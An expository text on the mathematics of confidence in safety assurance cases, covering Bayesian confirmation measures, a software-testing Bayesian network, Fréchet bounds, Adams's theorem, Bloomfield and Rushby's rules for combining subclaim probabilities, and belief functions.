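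Writing down the measured claim separately from the claim inferred from it can expose a bad inference. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the measured claim covered only surviving planes, it showed that a plane could survive heavy fuselage damage, not that the fuselage most needed armour. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, Abraham Wald concluded that planes with heavy engine damage had not returned, and advised armouring the engines.

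### The probability of a claim and the weight of the evidence

Let C be the useful claim and E the measured claim. An assessor's confidence in C before she considers E is the prior, P(C). Her confidence afterwards is the posterior, P(C | E). Since a high posterior may only reflect a high prior, Bloomfield and Rushby also use confirmation measures, which express how much the evidence supports the claim. One of these comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

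Good(C, E) = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

The two probabilities inside the brackets, called likelihoods, are the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. If the evidence is equally probable either way, their ratio is 1 and Good's measure is 0. With base-ten logarithms, a ratio of 10 gives a measure of 1. The measure is negative if the evidence is more probable when the claim is false.

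Odds connect this measure to the posterior. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. By Bayes' theorem, P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E), and the same formula holds for "not C". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

Good's measure is thus the logarithm of the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds.

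A claim can remain improbable even after strong evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a medical test that detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. If 1% of the population has the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies these odds by 10, giving 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. People given this problem estimate the probability at 85% on average. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that they are expressing how strongly the result supports the diagnosis. An assessor who did the same would choose a qualifier that describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of the claim.

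Bloomfield and Rushby use a confirmation measure to decide whether the evidence is good enough to accept, and the posterior probability as the confidence they carry up the argument. One of their examples shows why the degree of support should not be carried up: evidence can support a claim without supporting a conclusion that follows from it. If someone draws a card and reports an ace, the probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4, but the probability that it is red stays at 1/2, even though the ace of hearts is red. Probability is safer in a deductive argument because a conclusion is always at least as probable as the claim that implies it.

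The choice of confirmation measure also matters. The economist John Maynard Keynes proposed log [P(C | E) / P(C)]. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate this measure for an expert who moves from neutral (50%) to confident (90%), and call the result of 0.26 "rather lukewarm". But a probability of 50% can at most double, so Keynes' measure could not exceed 0.30 here. If the expert had become 99% confident instead, Keynes' measure would have risen only from 0.26 to 0.30, whereas Good's would have risen from 0.95 to 2.00.

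Keynes' measure is always close to zero for claims with a high prior, which are common in safety work. For these claims, the measures will probably disagree even when evidence is strong, although Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to agree. Good's measure has no such ceiling. To estimate it, an assessor must ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false.

### A network for software testing

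In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby work through the claim that a program is correct, given that it has passed its tests. Engineers derive both the program and the test oracle from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification can make the program wrong and also prevent the oracle from detecting the error.

A Bayesian network can represent this dependence. It is a diagram with arrows from each uncertain quantity to those that depend on it, and a table of conditional probabilities for each quantity. An analyst has to draw it by hand, because an assurance argument doesn't include such dependencies and networks generated automatically from the argument omit them. Bloomfield and Rushby use the following inputs, where "correct" means that the system meets the informal requirements behind the specification.

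| Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | None | 99% |
| System correct | Specification correct | 99% |
| System correct | Specification incorrect | 50% |
| Specification rated testable | Specification correct | 95% |
| Specification rated testable | Specification incorrect | 20% |
| Oracle correct | Specification correct and rated testable | 99% |
| Oracle correct | Specification correct, not rated testable | 70% |
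| Oracle correct | Specification incorrect but rated testable | 2% |
| Oracle correct | Specification incorrect, not rated testable | 1% |
| Tests pass | System correct, oracle correct | 100% |
| Tests pass | System correct, oracle bad | 50% |
| Tests pass | System incorrect, oracle correct | 5% |
| Tests pass | System incorrect, oracle bad | 30% |

Before anyone runs a test, the probability that the system is correct is

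0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.9851,

or odds of about 66. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the tests pass with probability 98.53% if the system is correct and 33.07% if it is not. The evidence is therefore only about three times as likely under correctness, and Good's measure is 0.47. Multiplying the prior odds by three gives odds of about 197, which is the reported posterior of 99.49%.

The claim is near-certain mainly because it was near-certain before the tests. An assessor who started from 50% and accepted the same likelihoods would have reached only 75%. The tests do add some support, reducing the doubt from 1.49% to 0.51%, but "near-certain" would be a poor description of the evidence, even though it fits the claim. If the tests fail, the probability that the system is correct is still 59.21%.

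The reported 33.07% doesn't follow from the inputs in the table, which give 13.7%. All the published results can be reproduced if an incorrect system with a bad oracle passes the tests with a probability of about 86% instead of 30%, so the network that Bloomfield and Rushby ran probably differed from their text in this one entry. With the 30% in the text, the tests would multiply the odds by about seven and the posterior would be 99.8%, still mostly because of the prior.

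The tests discriminate poorly because the oracle tends to be bad when the system is incorrect. About a third of the probability that the system is incorrect comes from an incorrect specification, which almost always leads to a bad oracle. With the inputs in the table, the probability of a bad oracle is 35% if the system is incorrect but only 3% if it is correct.

More tests with the same oracle would help little. Suppose that the results of two batches of tests depend only on the system and the oracle. With the 86% entry, a second successful batch would multiply the odds by only about 1.3. Bloomfield and Rushby explain the general principle with a formula. If an assessor has already accepted evidence E₁, then further evidence E₂ multiplies the probability of C by

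P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

This factor is large only if E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but unsurprising given both E₁ and C. After successful tests, further successes are unsurprising, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines the code without running it.

### Requiring a testable specification

An oracle is hard to check directly. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors could instead judge the specification's testability, meaning how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal whether it meets the informal requirements. The next table compares the results with and without a rule that testing may start only if assessors rate the specification testable. The priors and ratios follow from Bloomfield and Rushby's figures.

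| | No testability requirement | Specification rated testable |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the system is correct, before testing | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Tests pass if the system is correct | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| Tests pass if the system is incorrect | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Ratio of the two likelihoods | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Probability that the system is correct, after a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Probability that the system is correct, after a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

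The prior rises slightly because correct specifications are more often testable. Most of the improvement comes from the tests, which now multiply the odds by 7.5 instead of 3. A manager who compared only the posteriors would see a gain of about a third of a percentage point and might conclude that the extra review was not worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby think similar reasoning may explain why parts of DO-178C require engineers to ensure that each low-level requirement can be verified.

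Bloomfield and Rushby say that they "plucked from the air" the probabilities in the example and that nobody should consider them realistic. They value the network for "what if" experiments that show how the quantities affect one another, but those lessons also depend on the inputs. The oracle matters so much here because, under the chosen inputs, an incorrect specification almost always ruins it. An engineer would need evidence that it does before spending money on testability reviews.

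### Where the priors and likelihoods come from

*Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems* (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997) describes how an expert filled in such tables for the specification of a nuclear safety system. The expert was an independent assessor who reviewed such systems for a safety authority. For most quantities, the assessor started from frequencies in earlier, similar systems and looked for trends. The assessor then used judgement to correct these figures for the small number of systems and their peculiarities, so the resulting probabilities are not based on records alone.

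One of their tables gives the probability that the licensee, the company responsible for the plant, finds no valid problems when it checks a specification. If the check is of low quality, this probability is 95% for a specification the assessor would grade "wonderful" and 10% for an "awful" one, so finding no problems is 9.5 times as likely for the wonderful specification. If the check is of high quality, the probabilities are 80% and 2%, a ratio of 40. Two assessors who agree that the licensee found no problems could therefore still disagree about how strongly this supports the specification, because they disagree about the quality of the check.

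For some tables, the assessor did not judge every entry separately. Fenton and colleagues obtained figures for the extreme and middle grades and interpolated the others. For example, the table gives a 22% probability that a low-quality check finds nothing wrong with an "unsatisfactory" specification, because 22% lies 15% of the way from the figure for "awful" (10%) to the figure for "OK" (90%). The assessor could adjust interpolated values afterwards, but readers can't tell from the figure alone whether the assessor reviewed it.

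Large tables were harder to complete. The table for one quantity, which depended on five others, needed 324 entries, and the team had not yet completed it to the assessor's satisfaction. Fenton and colleagues also ran the unfinished network on hypothetical findings, mainly to explore it and look for errors. When the manufacturer's own verification appeared unsatisfactory, the probability of an "unsatisfactory" specification rose from 29% to 57%, but the probability of an "awful" one fell from 7.1% to 4.4%. It is odd that a poor verification result should make the worst rating less likely, and this would give an assessor reason to recheck the tables.

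*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions one practitioner who had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on priors. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that likelihoods are often easier to estimate than posteriors because they concern concrete observations. Engineers can sometimes measure likelihoods, for instance by planting known faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch.

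The prior for a new system is harder to check. An assessor who compares the system with everything its developer has built may start from a very different prior than one who compares it only with systems of similar complexity. Conclusions drawn from failure-free operation also depend on the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no serious faults.

### Same evidence, different qualifiers

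Assessors who agree on the likelihoods also agree on the weight of the evidence, but they may still reach very different posteriors if their priors differ. The following table applies the likelihood ratio of three from the software example to four priors.

| Confidence before the tests | Confidence after the tests | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 75% | 0.47 |
| 90% | 96% | 0.47 |
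| 98.5% | 99.5% | 0.47 |

Two assessors who agree about the tests could reasonably reach different conclusions, one calling the program "probably incorrect" and the other "almost certainly correct", because they started from very different priors. Rereading the test report would not resolve this, so they would need to discuss why their priors differ and perhaps look for evidence about how the developer works.

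A disagreement about the prior can also change the likelihoods. Suppose a second assessor accepts every conditional probability in the network, including the 86% entry, but is 90% rather than 99% confident that the specification is correct. Her prior that the system is correct is then 94.1%. She also thinks an incorrect system is much more likely to have a bad oracle, so a pass multiplies her odds by only 1.3. Her posterior is 95.5%, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby report 99.49%. She is left with about nine times as much doubt from the same successful tests.

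If an assessor records her prior and the two likelihoods along with the posterior, a reader who disagrees with any of these inputs can recalculate the result. The record also helps prevent double counting. For example, an assessor may start with a high prior because the program's developer follows a careful process, then count that process again when the assurance case cites it as separate evidence for the same claim.

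## Combining probabilities from subclaims to the top claim

Once assessors have a probability for each claim that rests directly on evidence, they need a rule for combining these into probabilities for the claims above. Suppose they are 90% sure of one subclaim, 85% sure of a second and 80% sure of a third. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby list seven ways of combining these figures, with results from 55% to 99.7%. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which rule fits the argument takes judgement because the results are probabilities of different things.

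### Bounds on "and" and "or"

Let a and b be an assessor's confidence in claims A and B. "A and B" is false whenever at least one of them is false. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the doubt in "A and B" is at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), and the confidence in it is at least a + b − 1. It also can't be more than a or more than b, since both claims have to be true. This gives

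max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A ∧ B) ≤ min(a, b).

"A or B" is at least as probable as the more probable of the two claims, and at most as probable as their sum:

max(a, b) ≤ P(A ∨ B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

These are the Fréchet bounds. For more than two claims, the lower bound on the conjunction is one minus the sum of the doubts, or zero if that is negative.

If two claims each have a 95% probability of being true, the probability that both are true lies between 90% and 95%. It is 90% if the claims are never false together, and 95% if they are always false together. The probability that at least one is true lies between 95% and 100%.

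If two claims are independent and each has a 95% probability, the probability is about 90% that both are true and 99.75% that at least one is. For the two claims in the earlier example that rely on the same operating-system kernel, also at 95% each, the probabilities are about 94% and 96%. When claims share a cause like this, assuming independence gives too low a probability for "and" and too high a probability for "or". An engineer who makes this mistake is being cautious if she needs both claims, but overconfident if she is relying on one to back up the other.

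Success in one place can also make success elsewhere less likely, and the product is then too high for "and" as well. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on AI agents built from several components, notes that a certificate that assumes independence can overstate reliability, while the Fréchet lower bound is often too low to be useful. For four components that each work 75% of the time, independence gives a 32% chance that all four work, but the lower bound is zero. It is zero for any n components whose average reliability is 1 − 1/n or less.

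That paper's remedy is to measure how often components succeed together. In its experiments, such measurements supported a lower bound of 0.41, compared with 0.25 from data on pairs of components alone. This kind of data can come from components that run thousands of times, but not from a claim such as "the list of hazards is complete", which is true or false once for each system. Assurance cases therefore usually have to rely on judgement or the bounds.

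### Adams's theorem

The lower bound for "and" also applies to every valid argument. This result is usually credited to the philosopher Ernest Adams, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), Patrick Suppes established it first, in 1966. As Adams and Levine state it, the doubt in the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts in the premises.

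In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The doubt in the conclusion is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false, which is no greater than the sum of the premises' doubts. Kyburg's bound of 1 − kε is the special case in which all k premises have the same doubt, ε.

The theorem applies to a whole assurance case as well as to a single step. If every step is deductive, the doubt in the top claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the evidence-based claims, assumptions and sideclaims at the bottom of the tree. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs all of them, no tighter bound is possible without further information, because some pattern of dependence among the premises makes the doubt in the conclusion equal to the sum.

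If the conclusion doesn't need every premise, the sum of the premises' doubts is too pessimistic. The encyclopedia gives an example with four premises, p, q, r and s, and the conclusion "p, and either q or r". The doubts are 1/11 for p, 2/11 each for q and r, and 4/11 for s, for a total of 9/11. The conclusion doesn't depend on s, and leaving it out reduces the total to 5/11. Adams refined the theorem by weighting each premise by how essential it is. Here p has a weight of 1 because the argument fails without it. The argument fails if q and r are both removed, but not if only one is, so each has a weight of ½. The weighted sum is 1/11 + 1/11 + 1/11, or 3/11.

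In this example, the simple theorem gives the same answer if one discards r as well as s, since p and q are enough for the conclusion. Similarly, when two bodies of evidence in an assurance case each suffice for a claim, an assessor should count only the doubt in the better one, because back-up evidence cannot make a claim more doubtful.

Combining claims about failure rates requires adding both the limits on the rates and the allowances for error. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) shows how to do this for statistical limits on how often an AI agent breaks each of several rules. Suppose that tests support, at 97% confidence each, the claims that an agent breaks rule 1 on at most 1% of its runs and rule 2 on at most 1%. Adding the limits gives the claim that it breaks at least one of the rules on at most 2% of runs. Adding the two 3% allowances for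 error guarantees only that confidence in this claim is at least 94%. The combined claim is weaker in both content and confidence, and the calculation does not assume independence.

### Nilsson's possible worlds

Adams's theorem gives a minimum for the probability of a conclusion. Nilsson's *Probabilistic Logic* (1986) describes a method that also gives a maximum and works even when the reasoning step is uncertain. Let P stand for the premises of a step taken together and Q for the parent claim. The step is P ⊃ Q, which is false only if P is true and Q is false. Since P and Q can each be true or false, there are four kinds of possible world.

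| World | P | P ⊃ Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True |
| 2 | True | False | False |
| 3 | False | True | True |
| 4 | False | True | False |

Each world has some probability of being the actual one, and the four probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total for the worlds in which it is true. Suppose the premises have a probability of 90% and the step 95%. World 2 is the only one in which the step fails, so it gets 5%. P is true in worlds 1 and 2, which leaves 85% for world 1. The remaining 10% belongs to worlds 3 and 4, but nothing in the inputs fixes how they share it. Q is true in worlds 1 and 3, so its probability lies between 85% and 95%. In general,

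P(P) + P(P ⊃ Q) − 1 ≤ P(Q) ≤ P(P ⊃ Q).

The width of the range equals the doubt in the premises, because the argument provides no information about Q if they are false. If the step is deductive, P ⊃ Q has a probability of 1 and the range becomes 90% to 100%. The figure that assessors calculate by working up a deductive argument is therefore a minimum for the top claim, since the system may be safe for reasons outside the argument.

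The method also detects impossible inputs. For example, an assessor can't be 30% confident of the premises and 60% confident of the step. The step can fail only when the premises are true, so its chance of failing (40%) can't exceed their chance of being true (30%).

The number of worlds can grow very quickly as sentences are added, up to about a million for 20 sentences. Linear programming can in principle find the best possible bounds, but Nilsson thought that practical problems would usually be too large for it. To get a single probability instead of a range, he suggested choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds the least information to the inputs. In the example, this splits the 10% equally between worlds 3 and 4 and gives Q a probability of 90%. Hafver and colleagues make much the same choice when they assign a probability of 0.5 to a parent claim whose sideclaim is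 false.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby gave up their first two rules

In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby offered two ways to carry confidence up an argument. The first, the sum of doubts, is the Fréchet lower bound for "and". The second, the product, multiplies the confidence in all the subclaims and the sideclaim, which is correct if they are independent. They also defended the product for claims that depend on each other. They reasoned that every claim in a sound case has to be true, so an assessor who judges one claim already takes the others as given, and her figure is the conditional probability required for the multiplication. This argument holds only if assessors think that way, and someone who reviews a single claim with its test report may well not.

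They then tried both rules on a tree in which each step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, with 99% confidence in everything at the bottom.

| Levels of reasoning | Claims at the bottom | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 16 | 85% | 84% |
| 3 | 64 | 53% | 36% |
| 4 | 256 | 8% | 0% |

In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. The results for top claims are always very low and hardly depend on the argument. An engineer who put all 256 claims into one step would get the same 8% as one who organised them carefully. Extra work can also lower the result. For instance, adding the low-level requirements that Level D of DO-178C omits replaces one large step with two that are easier to verify. This should increase confidence, but the added claims lower the product unless confidence in the smaller steps is high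 enough to compensate.

These are good reasons not to use the results as estimates of how likely a system is to be safe, but they don't show that the calculations are wrong. If 256 independent claims each have a probability of 99%, the chance that all are true is about 8%, and the sum of doubts is still the best guarantee available when nobody knows how the claims depend on one another. Bloomfield and Rushby still use both rules as supplements, because a sharp drop in the calculated probability can show where an argument relies on a weak subclaim or on too many subclaims.

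### Seven results from three numbers

In their new method, Bloomfield and Rushby start from the ways in which the parent claim could be false, which they call concerns. Each subclaim eliminates some of these concerns, and confidence in the parent claim is the share of the total that the subclaims eliminate between them. Logically, they still require every subclaim to be true before anyone accepts the parent. For the calculation, they ask how the subclaims divide the work. The general formula is

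confidence in parent = k × combined confidence in subclaims × confidence in sideclaim,

where k is an optional factor for the strength of the inference and is normally 1. In their example of a step with one subclaim, confidence of 0.8 in the subclaim, 0.9 in the sideclaim and 0.95 for the inference gives 0.684.

The rule for the middle term depends on the structure of the argument. The table applies their seven rules to subclaims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

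| Rule | Argument it fits | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | The parent needs every subclaim, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product | The parent needs every subclaim, and they are independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | The parent needs every subclaim, and assessors judge each one given those before it | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
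| Plain average | Each subclaim covers one of three equally weighted cases | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | The cases have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Containment | Each subclaim supports the parent by itself, and the strongest covers everything the others do | max(0.9, 0.85, 0.8) | 0.9 |
| Diversity | Each subclaim supports the parent by itself, and they fail independently | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

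Bloomfield and Rushby give the weighted average as 0.865, but their expression equals 0.86. It would equal 0.865 if 0.8 and 0.85 were swapped.

The Fréchet bounds put the probability that all three subclaims are true between 0.55 and 0.8, and the probability that at least one is true between 0.9 and 1. The sum of doubts, the product and the chain give results in the lower range, and containment and diversity give results in the upper one. The two averages fall between these ranges, so they can't be either probability. If the parent claim would be false if any one subclaim were false, every result above 0.8 is too high, and an assessor can rule out the rules that produced those results.

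### Testing and static analysis

Diversity arguments use different kinds of evidence for the same claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing has not quite reached the coverage needed to show that a program has no unreachable code, so the engineers add static analysis. The assessors are 95% confident that testing rules out unreachable code and 90% confident that static analysis does. If the two methods fail independently, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which leaves 99.5% confidence in the parent claim.

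In this method, the assessor states, for each line of evidence, how confident she would be in the parent claim if she had only that evidence. The sum of doubts and the product instead use her confidence in each subclaim.

Without independence, the result could be anywhere from 95% to 100%. It is 95% in the containment case, where static analysis catches nothing that testing misses. Bloomfield and Rushby see little practical use for containment arguments but recommend the containment rule as a cautious limit when engineers can't justify independence.

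They also say that a lack of independence can change the result more when confidence is low. If both lines of evidence give 49%, the formula gives 74%, while the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. For safety, though, it is more useful to compare doubts. In the 49% example, the doubt could be at most twice the calculated 26%. In the testing example, it could be 5%, ten times the calculated 0.5%. The better the evidence, the more the result depends on the assumption of independence. Engineers can also break that assumption without noticing. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* gives the rule that two sources of evidence that share labels count as one, since a mistake in the labels would affect both.

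### What to do when the sideclaim may be false

The sideclaim in the testing example is that the two kinds of evidence are sufficiently diverse and independent. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence in it and multiply 0.995 by 0.9 to get about 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little if confidence in the sideclaim is low. But testing alone gave 95%, so by this calculation, running a second analysis that found nothing wrong lowered confidence in the claim.

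The total probability of the parent claim has two parts:

P(parent) = P(parent | sideclaim true) × P(sideclaim true) + P(parent | sideclaim false) × P(sideclaim false).

Multiplying by the confidence in the sideclaim keeps the first part and sets the second to zero. It therefore counts a false sideclaim as a total loss of support. The result is still a valid minimum, but in this example it is a poor one. If the two methods turn out to be dependent, the test results don't disappear. As long as testing would still justify 95% confidence in that case, the probability of the parent claim is at least

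0.995 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.9905,

or about 99%. With the formula of Hafver and colleagues, the result would be 94.6%. The three figures differ only in what they assume about the 10% of cases in which the sideclaim fails.

Multiplication, the harsher treatment, is reasonable for other sideclaims. If the engineers tested and analysed the wrong version of the program, neither result supports the claim about the version in use, and the assessor has no other evidence to fall back on. She should treat this doubt separately from the doubt about independence. With 98% confidence that the version was right and 90% confidence in independence, the minimum confidence in the claim becomes 0.98 × 0.9905, or about 97%.

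A gap in a list of hazards may or may not make the top claim false, because the system may cope with the missing hazard. Multiplying the subclaims' probabilities gives a minimum that the assessor can defend. A higher figure needs evidence about how the system behaves when it meets hazards that are not on the list.

### Averages and hazards

Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average when subclaims divide the concerns among themselves without overlapping. Their main example is an argument over two hazards. It needs three subclaims, they point out, because the hazards may also occur together. They suppose that hazard 1 alone accounts for 60% of the risk, hazard 2 alone for 30%, and everything else, including the two together, for 10%. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims, the result is

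0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.905.

Multiplying by 99% confidence that the three cases are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

The weighted average comes from the law of total probability, which applies when exactly one of several scenarios occurs. Each weight is the probability of a scenario, and the matching confidence figure is the probability that the parent claim is true in that scenario. Suppose the top claim about the factory press is "the controller will deal safely with the next hazardous event". The next event will involve hazard 1 alone, hazard 2 alone or something else, so averaging is correct and gives the claim a probability of 90.5%. Averaging also suits an argument that covers different operating conditions, such as day and night, if the claim concerns a single occasion.

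"The controller deals safely with every hazard" is a different claim. It is false if any of the three subclaims is false, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If the assessors are 80% sure that the press copes with the remaining cases, they can be at most 80% sure that it copes with all of them, which rules out the average of 90.5%. The Fréchet lower bound is 65%, and the product of the three probabilities is 68%.

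If the assessors knew that the press failed whenever both hazards occurred together, the average would still be 82.5%, even though the claim about every hazard would certainly be false. Bloomfield and Rushby would have rejected the argument as unsound before calculating anything, which is part of their reply to a critique by Graydon and Holloway. But this soundness check doesn't help with the original figures, because a subclaim at 80% may have passed it.

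Bloomfield and Rushby say that confidence in each subclaim is relative to its own share of the concerns. On one reading of this, probably the one they intend, the weighted average is correct even for the claim about every hazard. Suppose the assessors begin by presuming that the press has exactly one dangerous flaw, with a 10% chance that it lies in the remaining cases, and that the evidence then eliminates 80% of this possibility. The doubt left over from these cases is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Hazard 1 leaves 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%, and hazard 2 leaves 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%. These doubts, already scaled by their weights, add up to 9.5%, which again gives 90.5% confidence in the top claim. In absolute terms, the weakest subclaim on this reading is the one about hazard 1, at 94%, so confidence in the top claim no longer exceeds confidence in the weakest subclaim.

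The result therefore depends on what the assessors meant by 80%. People asked how sure they are that the press copes with both hazards together will most likely answer about the press as it is, without first supposing that it has one flaw and that the flaw is in how it handles that combination. Whoever collects the figures has to make clear both the question and what the weights measure. If the weights reflect the severity of accidents as well as their likelihood, the result is the share of the risk that the evidence covers, not the probability that any claim is true.

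### Chains and networks

In some arguments, each subclaim matters only if the one before it is true. Suppose the top claim is that the factory will take a faulty press out of service within a week. Monitoring must detect the fault, an engineer must confirm it, and the operator must then shut the press down. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* contains an argument of this form about withdrawing a dangerous AI system. The probability that all three steps succeed is

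P(detected) × P(confirmed | detected) × P(shut down | detected and confirmed).

With the figures in the table of rules, this is 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.761. The calculation looks like the product rule but doesn't assume independence, because the conditional probabilities already account for the dependence between steps. Using the unconditional figures of 0.85 and 0.8 instead of 0.89 and 0.95 would give only 0.612, since they include the occasions when a later step fails because an earlier one did. The wording of a subclaim often shows which figure the assessors have estimated. For example, "The operator shuts down the press within a day of confirmation" is conditional on confirmation.

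A chain is less convenient when the dependence comes from something that isn't a subclaim at all. The two claims about processor time and memory on a shared computer, for example, both rely on the kernel. To treat them as a chain, the assessor has to estimate how probable the second is if the first is true, and the only sensible way to do so is to think about the kernel. A Bayesian network lets her include it explicitly. Suppose she is 95% confident that the kernel is sound. If it is, each claim has a probability of 99%, and if it isn't, each has a probability of 20%. Suppose also that the claims are independent once the state of the kernel is known. Each then has an overall probability of about 95%, and the probability that both are true is

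0.95 × 0.99² + 0.05 × 0.20² = 0.933.

Treating the claims as independent from the start would give about 90%. The network also shows where more evidence would help. Increasing confidence in the kernel from 95% to 99% would raise the result from 93% to 97%.

Bloomfield and Rushby use their simple rules by default and recommend a network for steps whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. They suggest that drawing the network is usually enough to show whether a step is of this kind. Their example is the software-testing problem in which a mistake in the specification can corrupt both the program and the test oracle. In their assurance argument for this example, they give 99% confidence that the specification is correct, 97% that the tests passed and 92% that the oracle is correct, and average these to get 96% for the claim that the software is correct. This average has no clear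 interpretation, because the three subclaims aren't alternative cases of which one occurs, and because a successful test means much less if the oracle is bad. The network represents these connections directly.

Bloomfield and Rushby mention that, for common combinations of evidence, developing a theory of the combination once and reusing it takes less work than building a network. For instance, if researchers know which classes of fault a testing method detects, they could pair it with an analysis that detects the others.

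An assessor can also work out the Fréchet bounds before deciding whether she needs a network. For the two claims about the shared computer, the bounds put the probability that both are true between about 90% and 95%. If the decision requires 85%, every value in that range is high enough, so the dependence between the claims doesn't matter. If it requires 92%, she has to find out how the claims depend on the kernel, because assuming independence gives a result just below 92% and the network gives one just above it.

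## Separating disbelief from ignorance: belief functions and opinion triangles

A probability of 50% can mean that strong evidence for a claim balances strong evidence against it, or that there is no evidence either way. If one analysis tool finds no fault in the stopping code of the factory press and an equally good tool finds one, an assessor might put the probability that the code is correct at 50%. She might also have said 50% before anyone ran either tool, as Hafver and colleagues do when they assign 0.5 to a parent claim whose sideclaim is false. The 50% alone therefore doesn't show whether someone needs to explain conflicting results or run an analysis that is missing.

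Belief functions represent ignorance with a separate number. They are popular in research on assurance cases. Graydon and Holloway (2016) surveyed twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, and six of them used belief functions or closely related methods.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the foundations of Dempster-Shafer theory in 1967, and Glenn Shafer extended it in 1976. An assessor using the theory divides one unit of belief into portions, called masses, and assigns each to a set of possibilities. A mass on a set with several members expresses the belief that the truth lies in that set, without favouring any member.

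Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with noisy sensors that observe a signal light. An assessor might assign a mass of 0.5 to green, 0.3 to "yellow or green" and 0.2 to "red, yellow or green", which means "don't know". The belief in a set is the total mass on that set and its subsets, so the belief in "yellow or green" is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The plausibility of a set is one minus the belief in its negation, so the plausibility of red is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Yellow has a belief of 0 because no mass is on yellow alone, but a plausibility of 0.5 because half the mass is on sets that include it.

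A claim can only be true or false, so the assessor chooses three masses. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) uses the example of an indicator light, with a mass of 0.2 on "on", 0.5 on "off" and 0.3 on "on or off". The belief that the light is on is 0.2 and the plausibility is 0.5. The gap of 0.3 measures the assessor's ignorance. If she put no mass on "on or off", belief and plausibility would be equal and she would have an ordinary probability.

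### Jøsang's opinion triangle

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic describes the same three portions as an opinion (b, d, u), for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Because the three add up to 1, every opinion is a point in a triangle whose corners are complete belief, complete disbelief and complete uncertainty. Uncertainty here means only the portion committed to neither the claim nor its negation, so an assessor whose opinion is (0.5, 0.5, 0) has zero uncertainty even though she thinks the claim is equally likely to be true or false.

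An assessor can derive an opinion from counts. With r observations in favour of a claim and s against it, the usual formulas, as Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) present them in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, are

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The 2 is a conventional weight that determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. To get a single probability, the assessor also needs a base rate a, the probability she would assign without any evidence. The expected probability is b + a × u. With a base rate of 0.5, very different bodies of evidence can give the same result.

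| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 for, 5 against | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| 500 for, 500 against | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

Each opinion corresponds to a beta distribution, a curve that shows how credible each possible value of the probability is. The curve is flat with no observations and narrows to a peak around 0.5 after a thousand.

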